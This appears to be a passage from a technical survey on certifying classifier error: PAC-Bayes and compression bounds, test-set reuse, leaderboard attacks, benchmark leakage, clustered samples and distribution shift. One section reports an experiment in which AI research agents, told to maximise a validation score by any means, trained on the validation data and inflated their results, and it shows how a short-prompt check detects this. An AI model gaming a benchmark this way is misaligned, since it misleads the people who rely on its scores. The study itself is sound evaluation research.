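Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, minimised a PAC-Bayes bound directly and obtained informative error bounds for noisy networks with millions of parameters, trained on only tens of thousands of examples. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists their MNIST bound as about 17%, for a test error of about 2.5%. It also lists a 2021 bound from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues of about 2.3%, for a noisy network with a test error of about 1.4%.

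Bounds for compressed networks were looser. On MNIST, Zhou and colleagues reported a bound of about 46% in 2019, and Lotfi and colleagues reported 11.6% in 2022. Both networks had test errors of about 1%. Lotfi and colleagues also reported bounds of about 58% on CIFAR-10 and 94.6% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, so random guessing gives a 99% error. In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues extended the method to language models by compressing a small adjustment to the weights. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal object that this kind of compression makes the language model substantially worse.

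None of these bounds needs data beyond the training set. Their figures are only roughly comparable, as Göring and colleagues point out, because they certify different things.

### Fitting the prior to part of the data

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues got much tighter bounds when they let the prior depend on data. The learner splits the training set, trains a network on the first part and centres the prior on its weights. Training then continues on all the examples, but the bound uses only the error rate on the second part, because the prior has to be independent of the examples used to compute the bound.

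This moves PAC-Bayes towards a held-out test. If the learner stops after the first part, then Q equals P, the divergence is zero, and the second part is a test set. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, came close to this on CIFAR-10. They fitted the prior on 60% or 70% of the training data, and the final divergence was only 1.62. The term ln(2√n/δ), which applies even if the network learns nothing more, was about 10. The noisy network had a bound of 14.0% and a test error of 11.3%. They also tried model compression, starting from a network trained on half of the data. The bound was lowest for descriptions so short that the compressed network improved only marginally on its starting point, if at all. In both cases, the second part of the data served mainly to test what the network had learned from the first.

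### With 30 to 60 examples

PAC-Bayes ought to have its best chance on small datasets, where holding examples out hurts most. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* tested this at 90% confidence on artificial tasks, each with 30 to 60 examples from two classes of points on a line. The experimenters trained neural networks to act as learning algorithms, to find out how tight PAC-Bayes and test-set bounds could be in principle. On 80,000 practice tasks, some networks learned to minimize a PAC-Bayes bound and others to minimize the test error. The PAC-Bayes networks also learned their own priors and, in one version, the formula of the bound. The experimenters then compared the average bounds on 1,024 new tasks.

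The best PAC-Bayes bounds used 40% of the examples to fit the prior and were slightly tighter than the Chernoff test-set bound at any split. The exact binomial bound was tighter still, but holding out 60% of the examples for it produced classifiers with about twice the true error of the PAC-Bayes ones.

Some of the disadvantage of PAC-Bayes comes from its proof. If a classifier makes one mistake on 18 held-out examples, the exact limit on its true error at 90% confidence is 20%, and the Chernoff limit is 24%. The standard relative-entropy PAC-Bayes bound gives 35%, even with a divergence of zero, because it includes the extra term ln(2√n). Langford asked in 2002 whether that term could be removed, and the question was still open when the experiment appeared. The paper proves that no bound from the usual PAC-Bayes argument can be tighter, on average, than the standard one without this term.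 When the divergence is zero, the standard bound without the term is the Chernoff bound, so the usual argument can't match the exact binomial bound.

With tens of thousands of examples, ln(2√n) hardly matters, but the learner can then easily spare some for a test set.

### Certifying the unmodified network

Bazinet and colleagues found a way to transfer a guarantee from a simplified network to the one in use. If the original network f mislabels an input, then either the stand-in h mislabels it too or the two give different answers. Hence

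true error of f ≤ true error of h + probability that f and h disagree.

Any of the three methods can bound the first term. The second doesn't involve the correct labels, so an exact binomial bound on unlabelled examples can bound it. For both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the experimenters set aside 10% of the training data for validation and 20% of the remainder (10,800 and 9,000 images, respectively) to measure disagreement. The original networks had test errors of 0.50% and 5.84%. The table gives upper bounds on their true error at 99% confidence. The last row shows what the exact binomial bound would be if the images set aside for disagreement kept their labels and the network erred on them at its test rate.

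| How the stand-in gets its guarantee | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a random subset, testing on the rest | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Model compression | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Sample compression (Pick-To-Learn) | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| No stand-in, labelled test set | 0.7% | 6.4% |

These are large improvements on earlier bounds for unmodified networks, one of which, based on the size of the weights, came to about 3 × 10^8 percent on MNIST. But the best result in each column still relies on a test set. When a network is trained on a random subset, the bound includes no penalty for the choice of examples, so it is a test-set bound on the rest of the training data.

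On CIFAR-10 the stand-ins are also much less accurate than the original. When a stand-in is wrong and the original is right, the bound counts the image twice, once as an error and once as a disagreement. The compressed stand-in had a test error of 14.95%, so it must disagree with the original on at least 9.1% of images. The sum of the two rates therefore can't fall below about 24%, however much data the tester has.

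Disagreement bounds are more useful when labels are scarce or someone wants to replace one network with another. Bazinet and colleagues took two language models that classify Amazon reviews and compared them with versions that store each weight in 4 bits. The disagreement bound for the best 4-bit version was about 2%. Replacing the original with it would therefore raise the error rate by at most about two percentage points, even though neither the original nor the 4-bit version had an informative error bound of its own.

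Göring and colleagues also certify unmodified networks, using the network's last hidden layer, where it represents each image as a list of numbers. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new image by a vote among the training images with the most similar lists. The method adds up limits on three rates:

- how often the nearest-neighbour classifier errs on a fifth of the training data that its network never saw;
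- how often it disagrees with that network;
- how often that network disagrees with the one trained on everything.

The method requires training five extra networks, and the third rate needs unlabelled images, for which the experiments used the standard test images without labels. For a large image network on CIFAR-10, the three rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. With sampling margins, the bound was 12.4%, compared with a test error of 4.3%. The best bounds were 2.6% on MNIST, where the test error was 0.6%, and 44.6% on CIFAR-100, where it was 19.4%.

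The certificate doesn't need the nearest-neighbour step. The held-out fifth has labels, so a tester could measure the partly trained network's error rate on it directly. That rate can't exceed the sum of the first two rates, so using it would give a tighter bound.

Their ImageNet limit of 23.1%, for a measured error of 20.9%, applies to a nearest-neighbour classifier built on features from DINOv2, a pretrained network, and not to a network's own output layer. It is a test-set bound from about 10,000 labelled images, and it is valid only if the features were fixed independently of the ImageNet images used to build and test the classifier. An exact binomial limit, with the same allowance for trying seven choices for the number of neighbours, would be about 21.9%.

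### A bound whose proof fails

Vashishtha reports a bound of 8.78% for the MNIST network with 4.2 million weights, which had a test error of 0.82%. The bound needs no extra data, and its margin doesn't depend on the number of weights. The method uses a Dirichlet process to put the prior on possible data distributions, and treats training as a fixed function from a data distribution to a network. Applying the same function to two distributions can't increase the divergence between them, so the divergence between the networks is at most the divergence between the data distributions.

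That step is correct, but here the divergence between the data distributions is infinite, because the updated distribution gives positive probability to the exact training images, each of which has zero probability under a prior spread smoothly over all possible images. The paper obtains a finite number by dividing the space of images into 256 cells and comparing only the cells. It acknowledges that the true divergence is the largest value over all possible divisions. A single division therefore gives a lower limit on the divergence, but the bound needs an upper limit.

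The test error did fall below 8.78%, but the results also show that the calculation doesn't guarantee this. The margin is 8.70 points for all six networks tested, from a linear classifier to the largest, because it depends only on how many images fall in each cell. Random labels wouldn't change those counts, so a network that memorised random labels would get a limit of about 8.7%, although its true error would be 90%.

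### Language models

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, give lower limits on the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter language model trained with rewards for answers that a program could check. They train a strong "teacher", then train a "student" to imitate it by adjusting very few numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. The bound's complexity term depends only on the description of the student, so the teacher can be as complicated as they like. The guarantee covers only the student, which keeps 84 to 97% of the teacher's performance.

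A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Zhu and colleagues treat the randomness as an extra input drawn along with the prompt, which makes the answer a fixed function of prompt, randomness and weights. With r sampled answers for each of n prompts,

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√r) × √((b ln 2 + 2 ln b + ln(2/δ))/(2n)).

For the 456,285 prompts in the mathematics dataset, with 64 answers per prompt, a student described in 5,000 bits would lose about 7 points.

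The other datasets had 504,885 programming tasks, 438,908 general-knowledge questions and about 2.5 million requests to write database queries. At 95% confidence, the limits were 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above that of the original model. The limits need no data beyond the training prompts, but they do require that the original model was fixed independently of those prompts. The general-knowledge set includes public benchmarks such as MMLU, and its limit doesn't hold if the original model saw those questions in training.

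A small test set would have given a tighter bound. To save computing, Zhu and colleagues estimate the student's training accuracy from 4,096 prompts, and this estimate alone adds 2.2 points to the margin. If they had kept those prompts, less than 1% of the mathematics set, out of training and tested the student on them, Hoeffding's inequality would have given a total margin of 1.9 points. The same test set could also have certified the stronger teacher.

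### Certifying a classifier and explaining it

For certification, then, a training-data bound is worth considering only when labelled examples are scarce. Many theorists instead want to explain why large networks generalize at all. Dziugaite and Roy argue that an explanation requires non-vacuous bounds. That is reasonable, since a bound of 900% holds whether or not the network generalizes. But a small bound isn't enough. Test-set bounds are small, but they don't explain why a network generalizes because they use only its errors on test examples. The bound's complexity term also has to measure something that distinguishes networks that generalize from networks that memorise.

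Description length does this to some extent. A valid error bound for a network that fits 50,000 random labels in ten categories must be at least 90%. Except on rare samples, therefore, no code fixed in advance can describe such a network in fewer than about 117,000 bits. Bazinet and colleagues' compressed CIFAR-10 network took only about 240 bits. But those bits describe changes to a network that had already learned from half of the data, so they leave most of the compressed network's success unexplained. An explanation of why a compressed network generalizes applies to the original network only as far as the two behave alike.

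Göring and colleagues looked for an explanation in the hidden layers. They trained networks to label images correctly while a penalty pushed images of the same class apart in those layers. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, but test accuracy on photographs of house numbers fell towards the 10% of random guessing. This is good evidence that destroying the grouping of images by class can destroy generalization. Why ordinary training produces this grouping remains an open question in their work.

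Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal accept a looser certificate to get an explanation. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Their bound includes a penalty for choosing which features the model may use. For GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the bound on the average loss is 14.84 bits per token, compared with a measured loss of 7.37 and 15.62 for random guessing. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, the measured loss 6.43 and random guessing 17.97. Both bounds use 70,000 held-out sequences. They concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the frozen model would give a tighter bound, which for GPT-2 Small would be less than 0.1 bits above the measured loss.

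The bound's complexity penalty covers only the choice of features, not anything the model learned, because the model and the dictionary are both fixed before the test. This weakens the argument that the bound links generalization to sparse internal features. The penalty also measures sparsity poorly. GPT-2 Small used 24,399 of the dictionary's 24,576 features, and the penalty for choosing them was about 7 bits. Most of that comes from a rough formula for the number of possible choices. There are relatively few ways to leave out 177 features, and an exact count would reduce the penalty to about 1.4 bits. If the model used every feature, there would be only one possible choice, and the penalty would be almost zero.

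## What happens to the guarantee when a test set is reused

A test-set bound holds only if the developers choose a classifier without knowing anything about the test examples. Many developers test a classifier and use its score to design the next one. This adaptive reuse invalidates the bound even if nobody sees a test example, because every score reveals a little about the hidden labels.

Testing many classifiers on the same examples loosens the guarantee only slightly if the developers choose them all beforehand. Suppose a team freezes forty classifiers and tests them on the same 10,000 examples. By the union bound, each gets a fortieth of δ, and the exact 95% upper limit on the error rate of a classifier with 100 mistakes rises from 1.18% to about 1.34%. Hoeffding's one-sided margin for k fixed classifiers depends on k only through log k. It is 1.8 percentage points for forty classifiers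 and 2.9 for a million.

If the team looks at those forty scores and then builds a forty-first classifier, the union bound can still cover it, but the bound has to count every classifier the team might have built. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives the count for a team that always reacts to the same scores in the same way. Each score can take n + 1 values, so there are (n + 1)^40 possible sequences of forty scores, and each could lead to a different classifier. With 10,000 examples, the margin is 13.6 points. It now grows roughly like √(k/n) instead of √(log k/n).

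### Voting up a leaderboard

The larger margin isn't just an artefact of crude counting. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on a contest with two classes, where the organiser hides the labels and reports each submission's score:

1. Submit k lists of labels, each produced by coin flips.
2. Keep the lists that get at least half of the labels right.
3. For each test example, take the majority label among the kept lists, and submit the result.

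With 4,000 test labels, the kept lists are right about 50.6% of the time on average. A vote among them combines these slight advantages, so after 1,000 random lists the final submission gets about 61% of the test labels right, while the best single list gets only about 52.6%. The final submission's true accuracy is still 50%, because the scores contain no information about examples outside the test set. With k submissions and n test labels, the gain over 50% grows like √(k/n), so four times as many submissions roughly double it.

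The attack needs only one adaptive step, because only the last submission depends on earlier scores. Rounding the scores doesn't stop the attack unless the rounding is very coarse. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works if the scores are accurate to within 1/√n, which is 1.6 points here. Kaggle, a company that hosts such contests, rounded scores to the fifth decimal place, which is too fine to stop the attack.

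In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues produced the same effect with what looks like ordinary data analysis. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a coin-flip label. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets, then classified examples by a vote of the 500 most strongly correlated. The classifier's test accuracy was over 63%, although no classifier can have a true accuracy above 50% on such data. Applying Hoeffding's formula to the test result would have given an error bound of at most about 38% for a classifier whose true error was 50%.

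### Giving less feedback

Both examples depend on detailed feedback from the test set, and Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm withholds most of it. If a new submission beats the best score so far by more than a fixed step, the algorithm reports the new score, rounded to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old score.

Only a limited number of such improvements can occur, which leaves far fewer possible histories. For 1,000 submissions and 50,000 test labels, Blum and Hardt's theorem limits the leaderboard's error to about 9.5 points with the best choice of step, compared with 33 points from counting histories of exact scores. In general, for k submissions and n test labels, the Ladder's error shrinks like (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), so the number of submissions appears only inside a logarithm.

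The Ladder tells competitors nothing precise about submissions that fail to improve. Some such sacrifice is unavoidable because, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can accurately score many more than n² adaptively chosen classifiers. Blum and Hardt also reran a Kaggle contest with 1,785 submissions, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own step, and the top ten barely changed. This is evidence that the Ladder does honest competitors little harm, but it doesn't show that they needed it, since the contest had already shown little overfitting.

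Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout gives the analyst the training data but allows access to the test set only through an algorithm. For each classifier, the algorithm compares training accuracy with test accuracy. If the two are within a threshold, such as four points, it returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ by more, it returns the test figure with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that hardly depend on any one record. In the coin-flip experiment, this method prevented the false 63%.

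With the reusable holdout, an analyst can ask a number of questions exponential in n, the size of the test set, provided that fewer than about n² of them reveal overfitting. But the constants in the proof are very large. For 1,000 questions, with at most ten revealing overfitting and a tolerance of five points, the proof requires about 69 million test examples at 95% confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, a fresh test set for every question would take only 2.1 million examples in total. For a million questions, the reusable holdout needs fewer examples, 112 million against 3.5 billion. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the proof's values for direct use, and their own experiment used different ones.

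### Why reused benchmarks have held up

Most benchmarks still report plain scores. Researchers have published hundreds of results on ImageNet's 50,000 test images. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) think tuning has probably added thousands of unpublished trials. If the worst case were typical, those scores would by now be poor estimates of accuracy on new images.

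In 2019 Recht and colleagues tested the effect of reuse by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures closely, and running existing models on them. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) gives the drops in accuracy as 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too. If adaptive reuse had caused the drops, the newest models should have suffered most, because they had the most opportunity to adapt to the old test set, but they did not. Fregonara and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a difference between the old and new images, which would violate a separate assumption, that both sets come from the same distribution.

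Roelofs and colleagues, also in 2019, studied more than a hundred Kaggle contests. Kaggle computes public scores on one part of the test set and the final ranking on another, and competitors get no feedback from the second part during the contest. A large difference between scores on the two parts would suggest overfitting. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) report in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* that Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of one.

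Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect of choosing hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) by their test scores, a common breach of the rules. They trained 36,000 models, using eight architectures on each of five image and text benchmarks. For each architecture and benchmark, they ran 30 searches of 30 random settings, and compared the setting with the best test score to the one with the best score on separate validation data. Tuning on the test set raised test accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, and by up to 2.8 points on a small text dataset. When they tuned every architecture this way, the ranking stayed the same on three benchmarks, and one pair of near-equal neighbours swapped places on each of the other two. Tuning only one architecture on the test set was more harmful, because it moved that architecture up the ranking in 18 of 40 cases.

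These results are reassuring, but they don't test adaptive reuse. A random search picks its settings without looking at earlier results, so it is equivalent to testing k classifiers fixed in advance, for which theory already predicts a small effect. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that methods that learn from earlier trials could inflate scores more.

Similarity among models may partly explain why ImageNet and the Kaggle contests have remained reliable even though their users look at earlier results. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, two of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. A test set that overstates one model's accuracy therefore tends to overstate the others' too, which makes the union bound too cautious. Even without using this similarity, an exact binomial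 calculation shows that 50,000 images are enough to estimate the accuracy of 257,397 fixed models simultaneously to within one percentage point, at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality would allow only 550. Accounting for similarity multiplies the exact figure by about four. For adaptive reuse, however, the theorem requires similarity among all the models that researchers might have built, and a comparison of 66 existing models can't establish that.

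Having more classes also slows overfitting to the test set. Feldman and colleagues prove that the submissions needed for a given bias grow at least in proportion to the number of classes. Their best attack on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, gained about 3 points from 5,000 submissions, while the simple majority vote would gain about 7 points on a two-class problem of the same size. The attack considered only the few labels that an existing model ranked highest for each image, which removes much of the protection that many classes provide. They doubt that a well-intentioned researcher would do anything so elaborate by accident.

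In 2021 Arora and Zhang proposed an explanation based on description length. They imagine describing a model to an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from results on the test set. If the expert can rebuild the model from a short description, the Occam bound applies, however many test scores the researchers saw.

### Research agents with one bit of feedback

Researchers can easily start a new AI agent that has never seen past results, but they can't make a human forget them. Bertran and colleagues used this difference to test the idea of short descriptions on eight datasets, including census records, film reviews, photographs and text. A Claude agent, the explorer, repeatedly changed a training program and got feedback from a validation set, which served as the reused test set. The researchers kept further examples hidden from the agents to check the results.

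In the first experiment, the explorer saw exact scores. Another agent then condensed its strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens, and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from that prompt and the training data. The fresh agent came within 5% of the explorer's score, or beat it, at 38 of the 41 points where the explorer had set a new record. With an empty prompt, fresh agents only matched the explorer's first attempt, so the improvement came from the prompt. For a language model with about 30 unusual settings, 16 tokens were enough but 8 were not.

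This is good evidence that successful strategies are short, but it gives a weak certificate. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the margin for a 32-token prompt is about 20 percentage points on 5,000 examples. Bertran and colleagues note that the calculation is loose because it treats every string of tokens alike. It also covers only the reproduced model, not the explorer's own model.

The second experiment gives a usable bound for the explorer's own models. After each attempt, the explorer learned only whether the new model had beaten its previous best. It had at most 50 attempts and stopped after seven improvements, and the experimenters fixed both limits beforehand. The first attempt always counts as an improvement. By the jth improvement, then, the explorer's history depends only on which of the other 49 attempts were the remaining j − 1 improvements, and there are (49 choose j − 1)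 possibilities. Dividing a failure probability of 0.05 equally among the seven improvements gives a margin of

√(ln(2 × (49 choose j − 1) × 7/0.05)/(2n)).

For n = 5,000, the margins are as follows.

| Improvement | Possible histories | Margin either way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 2 | 49 | 3.1 points |
| 3 | 1,176 | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 18,424 | 3.9 points |
| 5 | 211,876 | 4.2 points |
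| 6 | 1,906,884 | 4.5 points |
| 7 | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points |

A single classifier fixed beforehand would have a margin of 1.9 points. If the explorer had seen 49 exact scores before its last attempt, the corresponding count would give a margin of about 20.5 points.

Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the relative-entropy bound again narrows the interval. For the final CIFAR-10 model, which classified 93.9% of the validation images correctly, it shrinks from 4.7 points either way to 2.5 below and 2.0 above. On the five classification datasets, accuracy on the validation set and on the hidden examples differed by at most 1.9 points. On all eight datasets, explorers restricted to one-bit feedback did at least as well as those with exact scores. Still, 5,000 fresh images would have given a margin of only about 0.7 points for the CIFAR-10 model, so a developer with enough labelled examples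 should reserve some for a final test.

The bound assumes that the agent starts with no information about the validation examples. Claude may have been trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet labels, and Bertran and colleagues concede that their experiments don't fully settle whether it was. This concern doesn't apply to their gene-expression data, which they generated artificially.

They also checked that compression fails when explorers overfit the validation set. They gave explorers the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. On several tasks, they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. The explorers trained on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on hidden examples. Fresh agents with 128-token prompts fell more than 5% short of the explorer's validation score at all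 38 of these checkpoints, and at only 6 of the other 64.

This method detects blatant cheating very well. But the fresh agents had no validation data to train on, so they could hardly have reproduced these gains even from a much longer prompt. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that a short prompt would reveal a subtler bias built up over hundreds of scores.

### Many ways of being best

Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers overfit so little because they react mainly to clear improvements on the previous best, in effect following the Ladder unintentionally. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection can disappear when a benchmark has many criteria. Suppose three models have error rates of 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10% on two tasks. Each is best for some weighting of the tasks, so each counts as an improvement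 for someone who uses that weighting and can receive feedback.

Allouah and Duchi calculate how large a test set must be, in the worst case, to track the best score under any weighting of the criteria at a fixed accuracy. For a fixed number of criteria, the required size grows like log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria exceeds a constant times log k, the size grows like √k, the same rate as for scoring every submission accurately. Going from 10,000 submissions to a million then takes ten times as many examples instead of 1.5 times. These rates assume the best possible feedback mechanism. With plain scores, where the bias grows like √(k/n) for n test examples, the same increase in submissions would take a hundred times as many examples. Announcing only the winner's name, without scores, still requires a test set that grows like √k.

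Allouah and Duchi then attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. Every submission was a router, a rule that sends each question to one of two existing language models, chosen at random. The final router sent each question to the model that most of the successful routers had used for it. Under one form of feedback, the attacker saw only new records for the overall score. Under the other, it saw a router's scores on all tasks unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on one. The attacker made 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks, and the researchers ran 250 trials. A false winner is a final router that came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. The score gap is the 90th percentile of the largest difference between the leaderboard's best score and the best score on held-out questions.

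| Benchmark | False winners, overall score | False winners, task scores | Score gap, overall score | Score gap, task scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56% | 93% | 3.9 points | 6.4 points |
| LiveBench | 76% | 88% | 7.2 points | 10.5 points |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99% | 2.0 points | 4.6 points |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61% | 100% | 3.5 points | 11.9 points |

The final router never came first on the held-out questions. Even feedback limited to one overall score produced false winners in most trials on three benchmarks, but these leaderboards announced every new record, however small. The Ladder announces a new record only if it beats the previous one by a minimum amount. On HELM Capabilities, requiring an improvement of at least half a point cut the share of false winners to 8% with feedback on the overall score, but only to 67% with feedback on task scores.

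Honest developers don't submit thousands of random routers, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes this problem. But ImageNet has one main score, so its good record is weak evidence that benchmarks with many scores will remain as reliable.

### Test items in the training data

Limiting feedback works only if developers learn about the test set through scores alone. If the test questions and their answers get into the training data, a model can memorise them, and even its first score is wrong. This is called leakage, and limiting the number or precision of scores does not prevent it.

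In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a language model with only 69 million parameters on the public test questions of MMLU, one of ten tests in the HELM Lite suite. The model scored 89.7% on those questions, compared with 80.9% for the best model on the public leaderboard, but less than 3% on each of the other nine tests. A test-set bound computed from its MMLU answers would be narrow but wrong about new questions, so the tester needs questions that are new or that the developers could not have obtained.

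## When test data are dependent or differ from deployment data

Even new, secret test examples can give a misleading bound if they are not independent, or not identically distributed with the data the classifier is used on. If many of them resemble each other, 10,000 examples may carry no more information than a few hundred independent ones. If their distribution differs from that of the data in use, the bound applies to the error rate on the test distribution, not the error rate in use.

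### A hundred characters from each of a hundred writers

Guyon and colleagues suggested that a tester could get 10,000 independent characters by taking 100 from each of 100 writers. But a program that misreads one of a writer's sevens will probably misread the others too. Suppose the program makes 100 mistakes on such a test, a test error of 1%.

If the tester chose the 100 writers independently, the fractions of characters misread for each writer are 100 independent numbers between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality then applies with n = 100, however strongly the characters within a writer's sample depend on each other. The one-sided 95% margin is √(2.996/200), or 12.2 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points for 10,000 independent characters. The upper limit on the true error rises from 2.2% to 13.2%.

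Part of this increase comes from Hoeffding's worst-case variance. The relative-entropy bound, which also works for fractions, gives 5.6%. But no method can get close to the 1.2% limit for independent characters without further assumptions. Suppose the program misreads exactly one character from each of the 100 writers. It might have the same error rate on 97.1% of the population and misread every character from the other 2.9%, which would make its true error 3.9%. A sample of 100 writers has a 5.3% chance of including nobody from that 2.9%. Because this chance exceeds 5%, any valid 95% limit must be at least 3.9% for this sample. Collecting ten times as many characters from the same writers wouldn't lower that minimum, but collecting one character from each of 10,000 writers would bring the limit back to 1.2%.

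The number of independent units also depends on the population of interest. If the program will read only these 100 people's handwriting, there are no unseen writers. Hoeffding's 2.2% limit then holds for the average error over the 100 writers, provided the tester draws each person's characters independently.

### Approximate corrections

Survey statisticians usually correct for clusters with a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of examples per cluster and ρ is the correlation between two outcomes in the same cluster. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independent examples that would have the same random error. For 100 mistakes on 100 characters from each of 100 writers, the normal approximation gives these one-sided 95% margins:

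| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent characters | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.16 points |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 5,025 | 0.23 points |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 917 | 0.54 points |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1.64 points |

Even a correlation of 0.01 halves the effective sample size, because each character has 99 others from the same writer. These margins are much narrower than the distribution-free ones, but they aren't guaranteed. For example, with a correlation of 1, the program misreads either all or none of a writer's characters, so 100 mistakes amount to one failure in 100 trials. The exact limit is then 4.7%, but the approximation gives 2.6%.

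The tester also has to estimate the correlation from the writers in the sample, who may not include anyone whose handwriting the program can't read. Bowyer and colleagues discuss a related correction, the clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of outcomes in the same cluster, here a writer. If the program misreads exactly one character per writer, these terms cancel the ordinary variance and the standard error is zero, although the true error rate could be 3.9%.

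They tested this correction on simulated benchmarks like those in their main experiment, but with several questions per task, as when a reading test asks several questions about one passage. The model's success rate varied between tasks around its overall accuracy. On small benchmarks, normal-approximation intervals didn't reach their stated coverage, with or without the correction. Only a Bayesian interval that modelled the clustering of questions by task had the right coverage at every benchmark size.

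The Bayesian method had an advantage in this experiment because it assumed the same distributions that generated the data, which guaranteed correct coverage on average. The simulated clusters were also strong, with an average correlation of about 0.6 between questions in the same task. The experiment is good evidence that small clustered benchmarks need wider intervals than testers usually report, but weaker evidence that a Bayesian model would get the width right on a real benchmark, where nobody knows how the clusters arose.

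### What survives a change of distribution

Let P be the distribution of cases in the test, and Q the distribution in use. The total variation distance between them, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. A mistake by the classifier is one such event, so

error in use ≤ error under P + TV(P, Q).

*On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) calls this the simplest bound in domain adaptation, the study of classifiers trained on one data source and used on another, and credits it to Ben-David and colleagues.

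Suppose 5% of a hospital's scans now come from a new scanner that the test didn't cover. If nothing else has changed, the distance is 0.05, so a classifier with a 1% error under P has an error of at most 6% in use. If it misreads every scan from the new scanner, its error is 5.95%, so the inequality can be almost exact. But it is often loose, because it allows for mistakes wherever they would raise the error most, and many classifiers cannot make mistakes in that pattern.

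Adding the distance between the test and deployment distributions makes a bound on very rare failures much looser. Three million trials without a failure support an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate, but adding a distance of only 0.001 raises that bound to about one in a thousand.

Another inequality multiplies the error instead. If no kind of case is more than W times as common in use as in the test, each kind of mistake becomes at most W times as common, so

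error in use ≤ W × error under P.

With W = 3, an error of 1% becomes at most 3%, and a failure rate of one in a million becomes at most three in a million. This bound is much better for rare failures, but it gives no useful limit for the new scanner, because the test contained none of its scans and W is therefore infinite. In both inequalities, the tester can replace the unknown error under P with its upper confidence limit.

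### Reweighting the test

If the tester knows how much more or less common each kind of case is in deployment than in the test data, importance weighting can estimate the error in deployment. It multiplies each mistake by the case's probability under the deployment distribution Q divided by its probability under the test distribution P. Importance sampling uses the same weighting, but here the tester didn't choose how the distributions differ.

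Suppose a test has 5,000 scans from each of two hospitals, with 20 mistakes at the first and 80 at the second, but 90% of scans in use will come from the second. Each mistake at the second hospital then gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each mistake at the first gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted error is (20 × 0.2 + 80 × 1.8)/10,000, or 1.48%, compared with 1% without weights. Calculating an exact upper limit for each hospital, with half the failure probability each, and averaging the two limits by the hospitals' shares in use gives an upper limit of about 1.9% on the error in use.

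Large weights make the estimate much noisier. If a group makes up 1% of the test but half of the cases in use, each of its examples gets a weight of 50. An average over 10,000 examples weighted this way is only about as precise as an average over 400 unweighted ones. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes bounds for importance-weighted classifiers that depend on the Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart the distributions are and is sensitive to large weights. These bounds assume that the same input has the same probability of each label in both distributions. In the example, scans that look the same must be equally likely to show disease at either time.

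### Why testers can't certify the distance

The distance and the ratio W both depend on two unknown distributions. Unlabelled inputs from use can show that the distributions differ. If a program guesses whether an input came from the test or from use, and is right 60% of the time on equal numbers of each, the distance is at least about 0.2. If it does no better than chance, the distance could still be large, because another program might tell the inputs apart. Two sets of photographs usually have no photograph in common, even when they come from the same source, so we can't rule out a distance of 1 from the samples alone.

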